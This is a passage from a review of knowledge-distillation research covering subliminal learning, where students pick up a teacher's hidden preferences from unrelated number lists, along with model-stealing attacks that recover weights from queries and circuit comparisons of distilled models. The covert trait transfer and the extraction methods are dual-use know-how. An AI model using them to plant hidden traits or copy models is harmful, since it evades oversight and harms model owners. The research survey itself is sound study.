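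In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this 100 times with three auxiliary outputs. The students classified 55 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly on average, and individual students ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. Guessing would give about 10 per cent.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) points out that the two sets of outputs interact only through the layers they share. When the teacher learned to recognise digits, its hidden layers changed, which also changed its auxiliary logits. A student that matches those logits has to change its own hidden layers, and tends to change them in a similar way.

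### The theorem

Cloud's group proved a theorem that explains why. It assumes that the teacher and the student start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce some loss, such as its error in classifying digits. The student then takes one small gradient step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, even ones unrelated to the teacher's task. The theorem guarantees that the student's step does not point away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student's step also reduces the teacher's loss.

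The proof is short if the student minimises squared error. Let Δ_T be the direction of the teacher's step and ε its size. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the student's inputs change with each weight. After its step, the teacher's outputs on those inputs have changed by about εJΔ_T. The student still has the old weights, so this change is exactly the error that it has to correct. Its gradient step is therefore in the direction

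Δ_S = JᵀJΔ_T

and so

Δ_S · Δ_T = ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

For example, suppose a teacher and a student start as copies of a model with two weights, a and b. The model's score for owls is a, and its score for some number is 0.5a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a by 0.1, which also raises its number score by 0.05. The student is trained only on the number score. A gradient step of the right size raises its a by 0.02 and its b by 0.04, which matches the teacher's number score exactly. This also raises the student's owl score by 0.02, a fifth of the teacher's increase.

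Now suppose the student's b starts 1 higher than the teacher's. Its number score is then 0.95 too high, and the step that corrects this lowers a by 0.38. The student's owl score falls because the difference in starting weights outweighs the teacher's signal. In ordinary distillation, by contrast, Stanton and colleagues found that shared initial weights made no measurable difference to fidelity.

The theorem covers a single step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be, so Kitkana and Arora followed the student through its whole training. Its steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78 per cent of the time, but on average they were almost at right angles to that direction (mean cosine 0.0075). When the researchers removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell from 55 to 10 per cent, while the student matched the auxiliary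 logits as well as before. The mechanism in the theorem therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect, at least in this network.

The signal in language models also seems weak at each step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each list of numbers by how much more probable the teacher's instruction made it. This score hardly predicted the effect of a single training step, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. But when they trained separate students on lists with different scores, the score's correlation with their total drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

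### Do the starting weights have to match?

The theorem shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for transfer, given its other assumptions, but not that they are necessary. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) gave different parts of the MNIST student new random starting weights. With enough auxiliary outputs, students still learned digits when all their hidden layers started from different weights than the teacher's, and even when they were convolutional networks and the teacher was not. But if the student's final layer for the ten digits had new weights, accuracy stayed at chance.

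Their explanation is that the auxiliary logits are random mixtures of the teacher's last hidden layer. A student that matches enough of these logits can reconstruct that layer, but needs compatible final weights to turn it into digit predictions. The condition on starting weights is therefore looser than the theorem's, but these students still shared their output layers with the teacher.

Tang and colleagues ran a broader test with language models, mainly Pythia, a family of open models. Some versions of Pythia share their starting weights but saw their training text in a different order, while others have different starting weights. The researchers trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers, using many different settings, and compared each student with a control trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

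Most pairs of different models showed little or no transfer, so an average could have hidden a real effect in a minority of runs. Tang and colleagues therefore counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and checked whether there were more of them than chance would produce. The table gives these students' share of all runs and their median gain over the matched control.

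| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 |
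| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these shared properties is necessary. The medians leave out the unsuccessful runs, though, so typical transfer between different models is even weaker than 0.8 to 2.5 points. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after very long training, which also made the student worse at ordinary text. Different models can therefore pass on preferences through numbers, contrary to one reading of the result from Cloud's group, but the group was right that sharing a starting point makes a very large difference. Liu and colleagues also found much weaker transfer between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models than within one model.

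Starting weights mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities through on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs with the same starting model had no consistent advantage. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include a value for "bear" at every position, even in text about something else. In a version that used only the teacher's top ten tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer.

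### What the numbers carry

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a student needs the teacher's sequences or only the numbers the teacher produces most often. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's responses. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's responses with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new lists had no meaningful order and no connection with their prompts.

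These lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer across four traits in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in four OLMo models. The shuffled lists in Cloud's experiment also preserved the teacher's number frequencies, but transfer largely disappeared. Simon Schrodi and colleagues got the same result with Qwen and Gemma. The share of the signal that lies in simple frequencies evidently depends on the model.

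Schrodi's group traced the rest of the signal to "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different preferences would continue a list differently. According to Brockers and colleagues, these make up about 5 per cent of the tokens but carry most of the signal. Leaving them out of the loss removed the effect.

This locates the signal but doesn't explain how numbers can change a student's view of owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. This shift affects the teacher's answers about animals and, by accident, its choice of numbers. A student of the same design can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats.

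Their interventions support this account. When they removed the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. Cancelling the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference. The account also explains why transfer between models is weak. The accidental effect on numbers differs from one model to another. Applying OLMo's shift made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

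A student often acquires a cruder preference than its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a student's probabilities changed for 30 possible answers. In 75 per cent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher told to prefer emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald".

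*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that training on numbers also changed how students represented images. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's trait, whether the teacher had been told to love the trait, hate it or just think about it. The students' text answers did depend on the instruction. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time if the teacher had been told to love it, and 3 per cent if it had been told to hate it.

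*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to a model's weights strengthened transfer. This is the expected result if the signal depends on incidental details of the weights, but the paper includes only one version of the test and notes that the link may not be causal.

### How fragile is the effect?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. LoRA's rank sets the number of additional weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning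 is an artefact of LoRA.

That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng (2026) got transfer at all ranks and with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate for each. Tang's group also found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia, using plain gradient descent, which Blank's group had found insufficient.

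Nief's other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that students usually showed the preference only if the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) was the same in training and testing. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, and in 12.9 per cent without a prompt.

The effect also varies widely between models. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested five models with number lists, and the probability of the target animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points. Most of that average came from the largest Qwen model, which gained 9.1 points, while the smallest Qwen model showed no gain. Preferences sometimes rose sharply during training and then fell again, so a test of the finished student can miss them.

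The same study reduced the average gain from 3.0 to 0.2 points by penalising students for moving away from the original model early in training. When students trained on written solutions to mathematics problems, a similar penalty removed most of the unwanted preference and kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics. But Kitkana and Arora found that this method hardly worked on MNIST, where accuracy fell only from 55 to 49 per cent. The student still learned to recognise digits, but more slowly.

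### Is this dark knowledge?

The memorised labels are closest to what Hinton meant by dark knowledge. The student gets them from the relative sizes of the teacher's probabilities, and raising the temperature helps. But Hinton thought these probabilities were valuable because they teach a student how to generalise, and random labels have no pattern to generalise from. The auxiliary logits are further from what he meant, because they have no right or wrong answers and the student is trained only on noise.

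The number lists fit the term "dark knowledge" least well. The student receives only the tokens the teacher chose, without their probabilities, so it trains on hard targets. What it learns also depends heavily on its own weights, so the same list can make one network favour owls and leave another unchanged. Many changes to a network's weights would reproduce the teacher's numbers, but only some would also change its favourite animal.

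## Does a network's function determine what goes on inside it?

A student that gave the same outputs as its teacher on every possible input could still have different weights and reach its answers by different steps.

### Different weights, same function

A ReLU network is one whose hidden units set negative values to zero. This one has a single input, two hidden units and a single output:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 3 max(0, x − 1)

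When x is 2, the hidden units have values of 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, leaves the output at 1. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million orderings that all give the same output.

Scaling a unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor also leaves the function unchanged. With a factor of 4, the first unit's term becomes 0.5 max(0, 4x). At x = 2 the unit's value is now 8 instead of 2, but it still adds 4 to the output. This works for every input and any positive factor c, because max(0, cx) = c max(0, x). If the unit has a constant, that must also be multiplied by c.

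These changes hardly matter for understanding the network, since they alter only the order of the steps and their units of measurement. Some networks can also change in other ways and still compute the same function. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that if two connected units are never active on the same input, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect. Splitting the first hidden unit into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1, gives a larger network with three hidden units that also computes f.

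*Learning the identity* (2026) describes the problem more generally by treating a network as two stages, g₁, which computes an internal representation, and g₂, which turns it into the output. For any invertible function h, replacing g₁ with h ∘ g₁ and g₂ with g₂ ∘ h⁻¹ leaves the network's overall function unchanged, provided the layers can represent the new stages. In the paper's experiments, networks that learned to return their input unchanged often had individual layers that changed it a great deal.

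### Two ways to add on a clock face

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock (10 + 3 = 1). The networks were small transformers, the standard design for language models, and they added numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. A transformer's attention mechanism controls how much information passes between tokens, and it can also multiply one input by another. The researchers compared networks with ordinary attention to networks with fixed attention.

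Both kinds usually placed the numbers around a circle, giving the number t the coordinates (cos wt, sin wt). Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the number of values and k is a whole number. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so w is 30 degrees.

Networks with ordinary attention tended to use an algorithm that Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found, called the Clock:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
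2. Add their angles by multiplying coordinates, as in cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or one o'clock.

Networks with fixed attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
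2. Find the midpoint between them.
3. Work out which line through the centre the midpoint lies on.

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but nearly at the edge. The third step needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units can easily compute these because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The resulting logits are approximately

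|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network used several circles with different values of k, which compensated for this. It was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with six.

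When Zhong's group isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Gradually strengthening the attention switched networks from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither, and only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks met the study's strict test for circles.

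The two algorithms are equally accurate, but their logits differ because the Pizza's include an extra factor. A student whose logits exactly match a Pizza network's therefore can't be using the plain Clock. But it could run the Clock and then multiply the logits by the extra factor, which would give the same outputs by different steps.

Later work disputes that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of units responds to numbers at roughly even intervals, and combining the groups leaves one answer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*,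 Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits, treating all the units behind each representation as a group. They concluded that the two kinds of network implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. The networks still differ in their logits, so whether their algorithms count as the same depends partly on how detailed the description is.

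### Recovering weights from outputs

Methods for stealing networks provide the strongest evidence that a function can determine a network's internals. The graph of f above is flat up to 0, rises with a slope of 2 until 1, and then falls with a slope of −1. Each kink is where a hidden unit switches on, and the change in slope (2 and −3) gives the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The flat part shows that both units are inactive below 0. Someone who knows that the network has two hidden units can therefore recover it from its outputs, up to the order and scaling of those units.

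Rolnick and Körding extended this idea to deep networks with many inputs. A first-layer unit switches on along a straight boundary through the space of inputs. A deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between the two. They proved that the outputs determine the number of layers, their widths and the hidden layers' weights, up to the order of the units and the scale of their weights, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, mainly that the boundaries of connected units cross. In practice, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks.

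Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher. They recovered a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters from 3 million queries, in less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003 on any input in the allowed range. Their largest network with more than one hidden layer had about 4,000 parameters and took 370,000 queries. The attack requires the following:

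- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker can choose any inputs.
- The network returns its raw output, calculated with 64-bit precision.
- All the hidden units are ReLUs.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the requirement that the attacker know the network's architecture. Their method tries increasing widths for each layer, starting from 1, and looks for signs of a wrong guess. For example, if it assumes 12 units in a layer that has 10, the weight vectors it recovers for the next layer end in two zeros. They report complete recoveries for a wide range of fully connected ReLU networks, but the method still needs the network's raw outputs for inputs the attacker chooses.

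### Why this doesn't apply to most students

An attacker can search for the exact inputs at which units switch on, but a student usually learns from a fixed transfer set. Suppose f is the teacher and every input in the transfer set lies between 0 and 1. On these inputs the teacher outputs 2x, so a student with the single unit 2 max(0, x) matches it exactly. The student learns nothing about the teacher's second unit, and at x = 2 it returns 4 where the teacher returns 1.

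A student of a different size can't be a copy of the teacher with its weights reordered or rescaled. Rolnick and Körding's theorem implies that two networks that meet its conditions and compute the same function must have the same architecture, as well as the same weights up to order and scale. A smaller student must therefore either compute a different function or fail to meet those conditions. In either case, the theorem doesn't show that the student's internal steps resemble the teacher's.

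The need for precision is another obstacle. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to a network's outputs is enough to defeat their method. The mismatches Stanton's group found in ordinary distillation are much larger than the errors in Carlini's copies.

### Many explanations of one network

Mechanistic interpretability aims to establish which algorithm a network uses, which can be hard even when all the weights are known. One method is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then interpret the circuit's units. Another is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. Changing such a unit should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step.

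Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 valid interpretations each. They tried only two candidate algorithms with the second method, but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

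The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers widened from two to five units, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one explanation.

XOR may be too simple a test, because it has only four inputs, apart from added noise, and many explanations are bound to fit. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They suggest that stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They also acknowledge that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

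This study concerns several explanations of one network, not several networks with the same function, so it doesn't show that the network runs many different algorithms. But if the usual tests accept thousands of explanations for each network, finding one that fits both a student and its teacher is poor evidence that they work in the same way.

### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with almost identical outputs. Each takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows its output at every pixel. The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by choosing which ones to mutate and combine. The researchers rewrote it in a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then trained a second network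 with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to match the first one's colour at every pixel.

Kumar's group compared an evolved network that draws a skull with a second network trained to reproduce its output. This is essentially distillation with a student of the teacher's size and a transfer set that covers the whole picture. The two skulls look the same, but the networks' hidden units behave very differently. Left-right symmetry appears in the evolved network's early layers but only at the trained network's output. Separate units in the evolved network also correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight in that network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes in the trained network produce meaningless distortions. The group found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple.

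They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it computes related things separately, and "entangled" because it mixes unrelated ones. To check whether a tidier organisation was hidden in combinations of units, they examined such combinations and changed many weights at once in random directions, but the contrast remained. Networks with only ReLU units, instead of the original's unusual mixture of activation functions, also learned disorganised representations.

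It's less clear how far the result extends beyond small networks that draw one picture. Kumar and colleagues offer suggestive evidence from language models. GPT-3 correctly added pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that larger models develop a unified method of counting, or just that they have seen more examples. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which proposes an extra loss to encourage regular representations, cites a recent suggestion that networks may be easier to understand than researchers once thought.

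Internal organisation can matter even when the outputs are right, because two networks with the same function today can become different after the same further training. In all three set-ups in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), networks were trained further on new targets, and those with the tidier organisation forgot less of what they had learned than conventionally trained ones did.

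### What training can add

A network's outputs determine its internals only under further assumptions. The recovery methods rely on assumptions about the architecture and on being able to choose inputs freely. Assumptions about training can also narrow the possibilities, because training is more likely to produce some networks than others that compute the same function.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) draws on earlier results that this randomness acts like a penalty on large gradients. A network that computes w₂w₁x gives the same outputs with weights of 1 and 4 as with 2 and 2. The penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 in the first case and 8 in the second, so noisy training favours equal weights. The paper proves that, in a class of deep linear networks, this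 penalty leads networks to the same representation up to rotation and scaling, even when their architectures and the form of their input data differ.

The theorem doesn't cover Kumar's experiment, because evolution produced one of the networks and the other trained without batch noise, using all the pixels at every step. Teachers and students usually learn by similar methods, so they may resemble each other more than the two skull networks do. But real networks aren't linear, and a student trains on different targets from its teacher, so only direct measurements can show how similar their computations are.

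## Does the student compute its answers the way the teacher does?

Two image classifiers can both recognise a cat, one by its face and the other by its fur. Researchers can often find out which cue a network relies on, without looking inside it, by altering the picture and checking whether the answer changes. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) used such tests in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* to compare students with their teachers. Each test also included a control network with the student's architecture, trained only on labels.

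### Inherited cues and weaknesses

One test used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's score for a class. The test compared the teacher's highlighted regions with the student's and the control's on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The student's regions were closer to the teacher's than the control's were clearly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

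In another test, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 teacher on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This teacher gave the same answer to a picture and a recoloured copy 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a smaller ResNet-18 control. A ResNet-18 student distilled from this teacher on pictures without the colour changes reached 82.1 per cent. A student whose teacher had no colour training reached only 74.0 per cent, so most of the first student's gain over the control came from its teacher's colour training.

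Students also inherit some of their teachers' weaknesses. An adversarial image contains a change, too small for people to notice, that is calculated from a network's own weights to make that network answer wrongly. Ojha's group made such images for each teacher, kept the ones that fooled it, and showed them to the students and controls.

| Teacher and student | Control fooled | Student fooled |
|---|---|---|
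| ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% |
| VGG-19 and VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| VGG-19 and ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| Vision transformer and ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% |
| VGG-19 and VGG-11, images made to fool another network | 69.0% | 70.5% |

The last row suggests that distillation doesn't make students much easier to fool in general. They become more vulnerable to images aimed at their own teacher, although they never had access to its weights. But they share only some of the teacher's weaknesses. Every image in the first four rows had fooled the teacher, so an exact copy of it would have scored 100 per cent.

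Distilling a transformer into a convolutional network passed on much less than distilling one convolutional network into another. It did not change the share of adversarial images that worked. A transformer teacher raised the ResNet-18 student's consistency under strong colour changes by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points for the ResNet-50 teacher.

A student can acquire some of the teacher's properties only by becoming less accurate. Ojha and colleagues tested networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the texture of an elephant, and counted how often their correct answers followed the shape. A teacher trained to rely on shape followed it in 81 per cent of its correct answers, and the control in 21 per cent. A student trained mainly on the teacher's outputs reached 50 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 61.5 per cent,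 close to the teacher's 60.2 and far below the control's 70.0. A student trained with more weight on the true labels was 70.7 per cent accurate but followed shape only 26 per cent of the time.

Students can also learn about kinds of input they never train on. In one experiment, the teacher trained on grey digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, while the student trained only on the grey ones. The student's accuracy on the coloured digits was 91.8 per cent, compared with 72.9 for the control. Distillation can also pass on a teacher's bias. The same researchers trained a teacher to label faces as male or female without any pictures of people from one racial group. Distillation made a student more accurate overall but helped it less on that group, even though the student's training set included it.

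### Cues the teacher never used

In most of those experiments, the teacher and the student trained on similar pictures. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave the two networks different ones. Each picture contained up to three cues to its label: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a picture of clothing attached to it, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the label. The cues can be combined into seven datasets, which gives 49 pairings of teacher and student data, and the researchers ran each pairing three times. Both networks were ResNet-18s, and the students trained only on soft targets.

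Wu's group defined a mechanism by how a model responds to changes in these cues. If g turns a list of cues z into a picture, a model f uses the set of cues I when

f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that has the same values as z for the cues in I

For example, a model relies only on the box if its answer stays the same when the photograph and the clothing change but the box does not.

When both datasets contained the box, students learned to use it and ignored the photograph and the clothing. Their teachers did the same, so these students faithfully copied a poor solution. But when the student's pictures contained both the box and the clothing, a student learned to use the clothing although its teacher had not. The teacher could answer correctly from the box, and its correct answers taught the student to recognise the clothing. A student can therefore give its teacher's answers on the transfer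 set by using a cue the teacher never learned to use.

Wu and colleagues also tried Jacobian matching, which trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs change when the pixels change slightly, and a contrastive method that aligns the two networks' last hidden layers. Both made students less likely to learn new cues in this way and often brought them closer to their teachers, but neither transferred mechanisms perfectly. The definition of a mechanism also covers only behaviour, so two models that respond identically to every change in the cues share a mechanism even if their hidden layers work differently.

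Ordinary text contains misleading cues too. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) tested distilled language models on data unlike their training sets. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence often follows from one that shares most of its words, but "the dog chased the cat" doesn't imply "the cat chased the dog". A student with about 71 million parameters was 82.0 per cent accurate on the usual test and 52.3 per cent on HANS, a set designed so that relying on shared words fails, where guessing would score 50. The student's question-answering score fell from 70.6 to 28.2 when the questions came from a different source. Its score for judging whether reviews were positive fell only from 92.7 to 91.4.

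Kannangara and Dutta say that students lose more than their teachers on unfamiliar data, because they pick up spurious patterns from the transfer set and copy the teacher even where it relies on such patterns. Their main comparison doesn't settle this, because it includes neither the teachers' scores nor students trained without a teacher. It does show how much the transfer set matters. Adding paraphrases of every training example raised the student's score on HANS to 61.0 per cent and on the unfamiliar questions to 51.9, though its score on familiar questions dropped to 51.5. The paper's proposed method, which gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answers were consistent across paraphrases, added only another 0.5 and 0.1 points on the two unfamiliar tests.

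### Ablation and patching

Researchers have to intervene inside a network to find out which parts of it process a cue. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Ablation means disabling one of these components, usually by replacing its output with an average, and measuring how much worse the network performs. If performance doesn't drop, either the network doesn't need the component for that task or another component can take over.

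Activation patching tests whether restoring one component's output helps a model recover the right answer. Suppose a model continues "1, 2, 3" correctly but fails when the numbers are scrambled. The researcher runs it on the scrambled prompt, replaces one component's output with its output from the unscrambled prompt, and measures how far the model's prediction moves back toward the right answer. If it moves most of the way, that component carries information that the task depends on.

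Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, used both techniques on GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, a student distilled from it. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and DistilGPT2 has 6 layers and 82 million. Both have 12 heads per layer. The task was to continue a number sequence in short sentences such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The logit of the correct number exceeded the logit of the last number given by 6.12 in the teacher and 3.75 in the student, so the correct number was about 450 times as likely as the last one in the teacher and about 43 times as likely in the student.

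They built each model's circuit from the components whose removal lowered this difference by at least 20 per cent. With everything else ablated, each circuit kept about 80 per cent of its model's logit difference. When the circuit was ablated instead, both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit. Haskins and Adams then matched heads in the two circuits by what they attended to. The table shows the effect of ablating each head. The drops in logits are the percentages multiplied by 6.12 and 3.75.

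| What the head does | Teacher | Student | Teacher's drop in logits | Student's drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moves numbers to the last token | −42% | −73% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Finds the next number | −35% | −78% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Tracks similar items | −28% | no counterpart | 1.7 | – |

The student carries out the three main steps in the same order as the teacher but relies more on a single head for each. It has no counterpart to a teacher head that, according to further tests, mainly records the previous number. One of the student's feed-forward blocks seems to do the work of two in the teacher, with similarity scores of 0.63 and 0.69. The student also lacks a teacher block that slightly favoured repeating the last number, and this probably helps it.

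Even matched heads in the teacher and student can differ. One such pair finds the next number. In the teacher, the five tokens this head promoted most strongly included the correct next number in 87 per cent of cases and the number just given in 59 per cent. In the student, they included the correct number in 97 per cent of cases and the number just given in 4 per cent, so the student's head does the same job more selectively.

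### Size, starting weights or distillation?

Haskins and Adams conclude that distillation restructures a model's circuits and makes it more fragile. They measured how the student differs from the teacher, but they didn't compare the student with a network of the same size trained without a teacher. A six-layer model trained only on text might have the same merged blocks and depend just as heavily on single heads.

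The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, because the student starts with a lower logit difference and an equal loss is a larger share of its total. Measured in logits, the head that moves numbers matters about as much in the student as in the teacher. The gap is still substantial only for the other two matched heads.

The researchers also averaged the effect of ablation over all components in three teacher-student pairs. The average drop was 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 12.2 per cent in its student, 6.3 and 16.9 per cent in the BERT pair, and 0.8 and 2.2 per cent in the Llama pair. Every student had half as many layers as its teacher. If half as many components share the same work, each should matter about twice as much. The average drop was between 2.6 and 4 times as large in the students, so halving the depth could account for a good part of the effect.

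Some of the resemblance may come from copied weights rather than from distillation. The Llama student began as the teacher with half of its layers removed, and was then trained by distillation. In the GPT-2 pair, the three matched heads have the same positions within their layers in both models (4, 11 and 1). The order of heads in a layer is arbitrary, so if the student had started from random weights, the chance of all three matching the teacher's positions would be about 1 in 1,700. In a second task, though, only one of four matched heads kept its position. If the GPT-2 student started from some of the teacher's layers, the missing head may have been in a layer that wasn't copied.

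To avoid comparing circuits by hand, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. They pair each teacher component with the student component whose activity is most similar, and calculate

A = average of S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

Here S is the pair's similarity, and I_T and I_S are the two components' influences, measured by ablation and scaled so that each model's most influential component has influence 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.5 and 0.3 contributes 0.72.

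GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77, even though DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, so two models can score that high without one being distilled from the other. The formula makes high scores likely because most components in any model have little influence on a given task, which brings the factor in brackets close to 1. Several teacher components can also share the same best match.

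The alignment score can be high even when the student can't do the task. With number words instead of digits, DistilGPT2 preferred the wrong answer and GPT-2 was confident in the right one, yet their alignment was 0.94. Haskins and Adams treat the weak link between the score and performance as evidence that models with similar outputs can differ internally. These cases suggest that the score can also miss important differences between them.

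Other researchers have compared features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts or operations. In a 2025 paper on distilled reasoning models, David Baek and Max Tegmark used a sparse crosscoder, which describes two models' activity with a shared set of features. Haskins and Adams report that Baek and Tegmark found that distillation reshapes a language model's features and produces specialised reasoning mechanisms. A new feature in a student shows that training changed the student, but the teacher may not have the same feature or use it in the same way.

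### Matching hidden layers

FitNets, the 2014 method by Romero and others, adds a term to the loss that trains a layer in the middle of the student to predict a layer in the middle of the teacher:

L_hint = ½ ‖f_T − r(f_S)‖²

f_T and f_S are the activity of the two layers for the same input, and r is an extra mapping that the student learns during training and can discard afterwards. The mapping is necessary because the layers usually have different widths. It also means that the student's layer need only contain the teacher's information in a form that r can extract.

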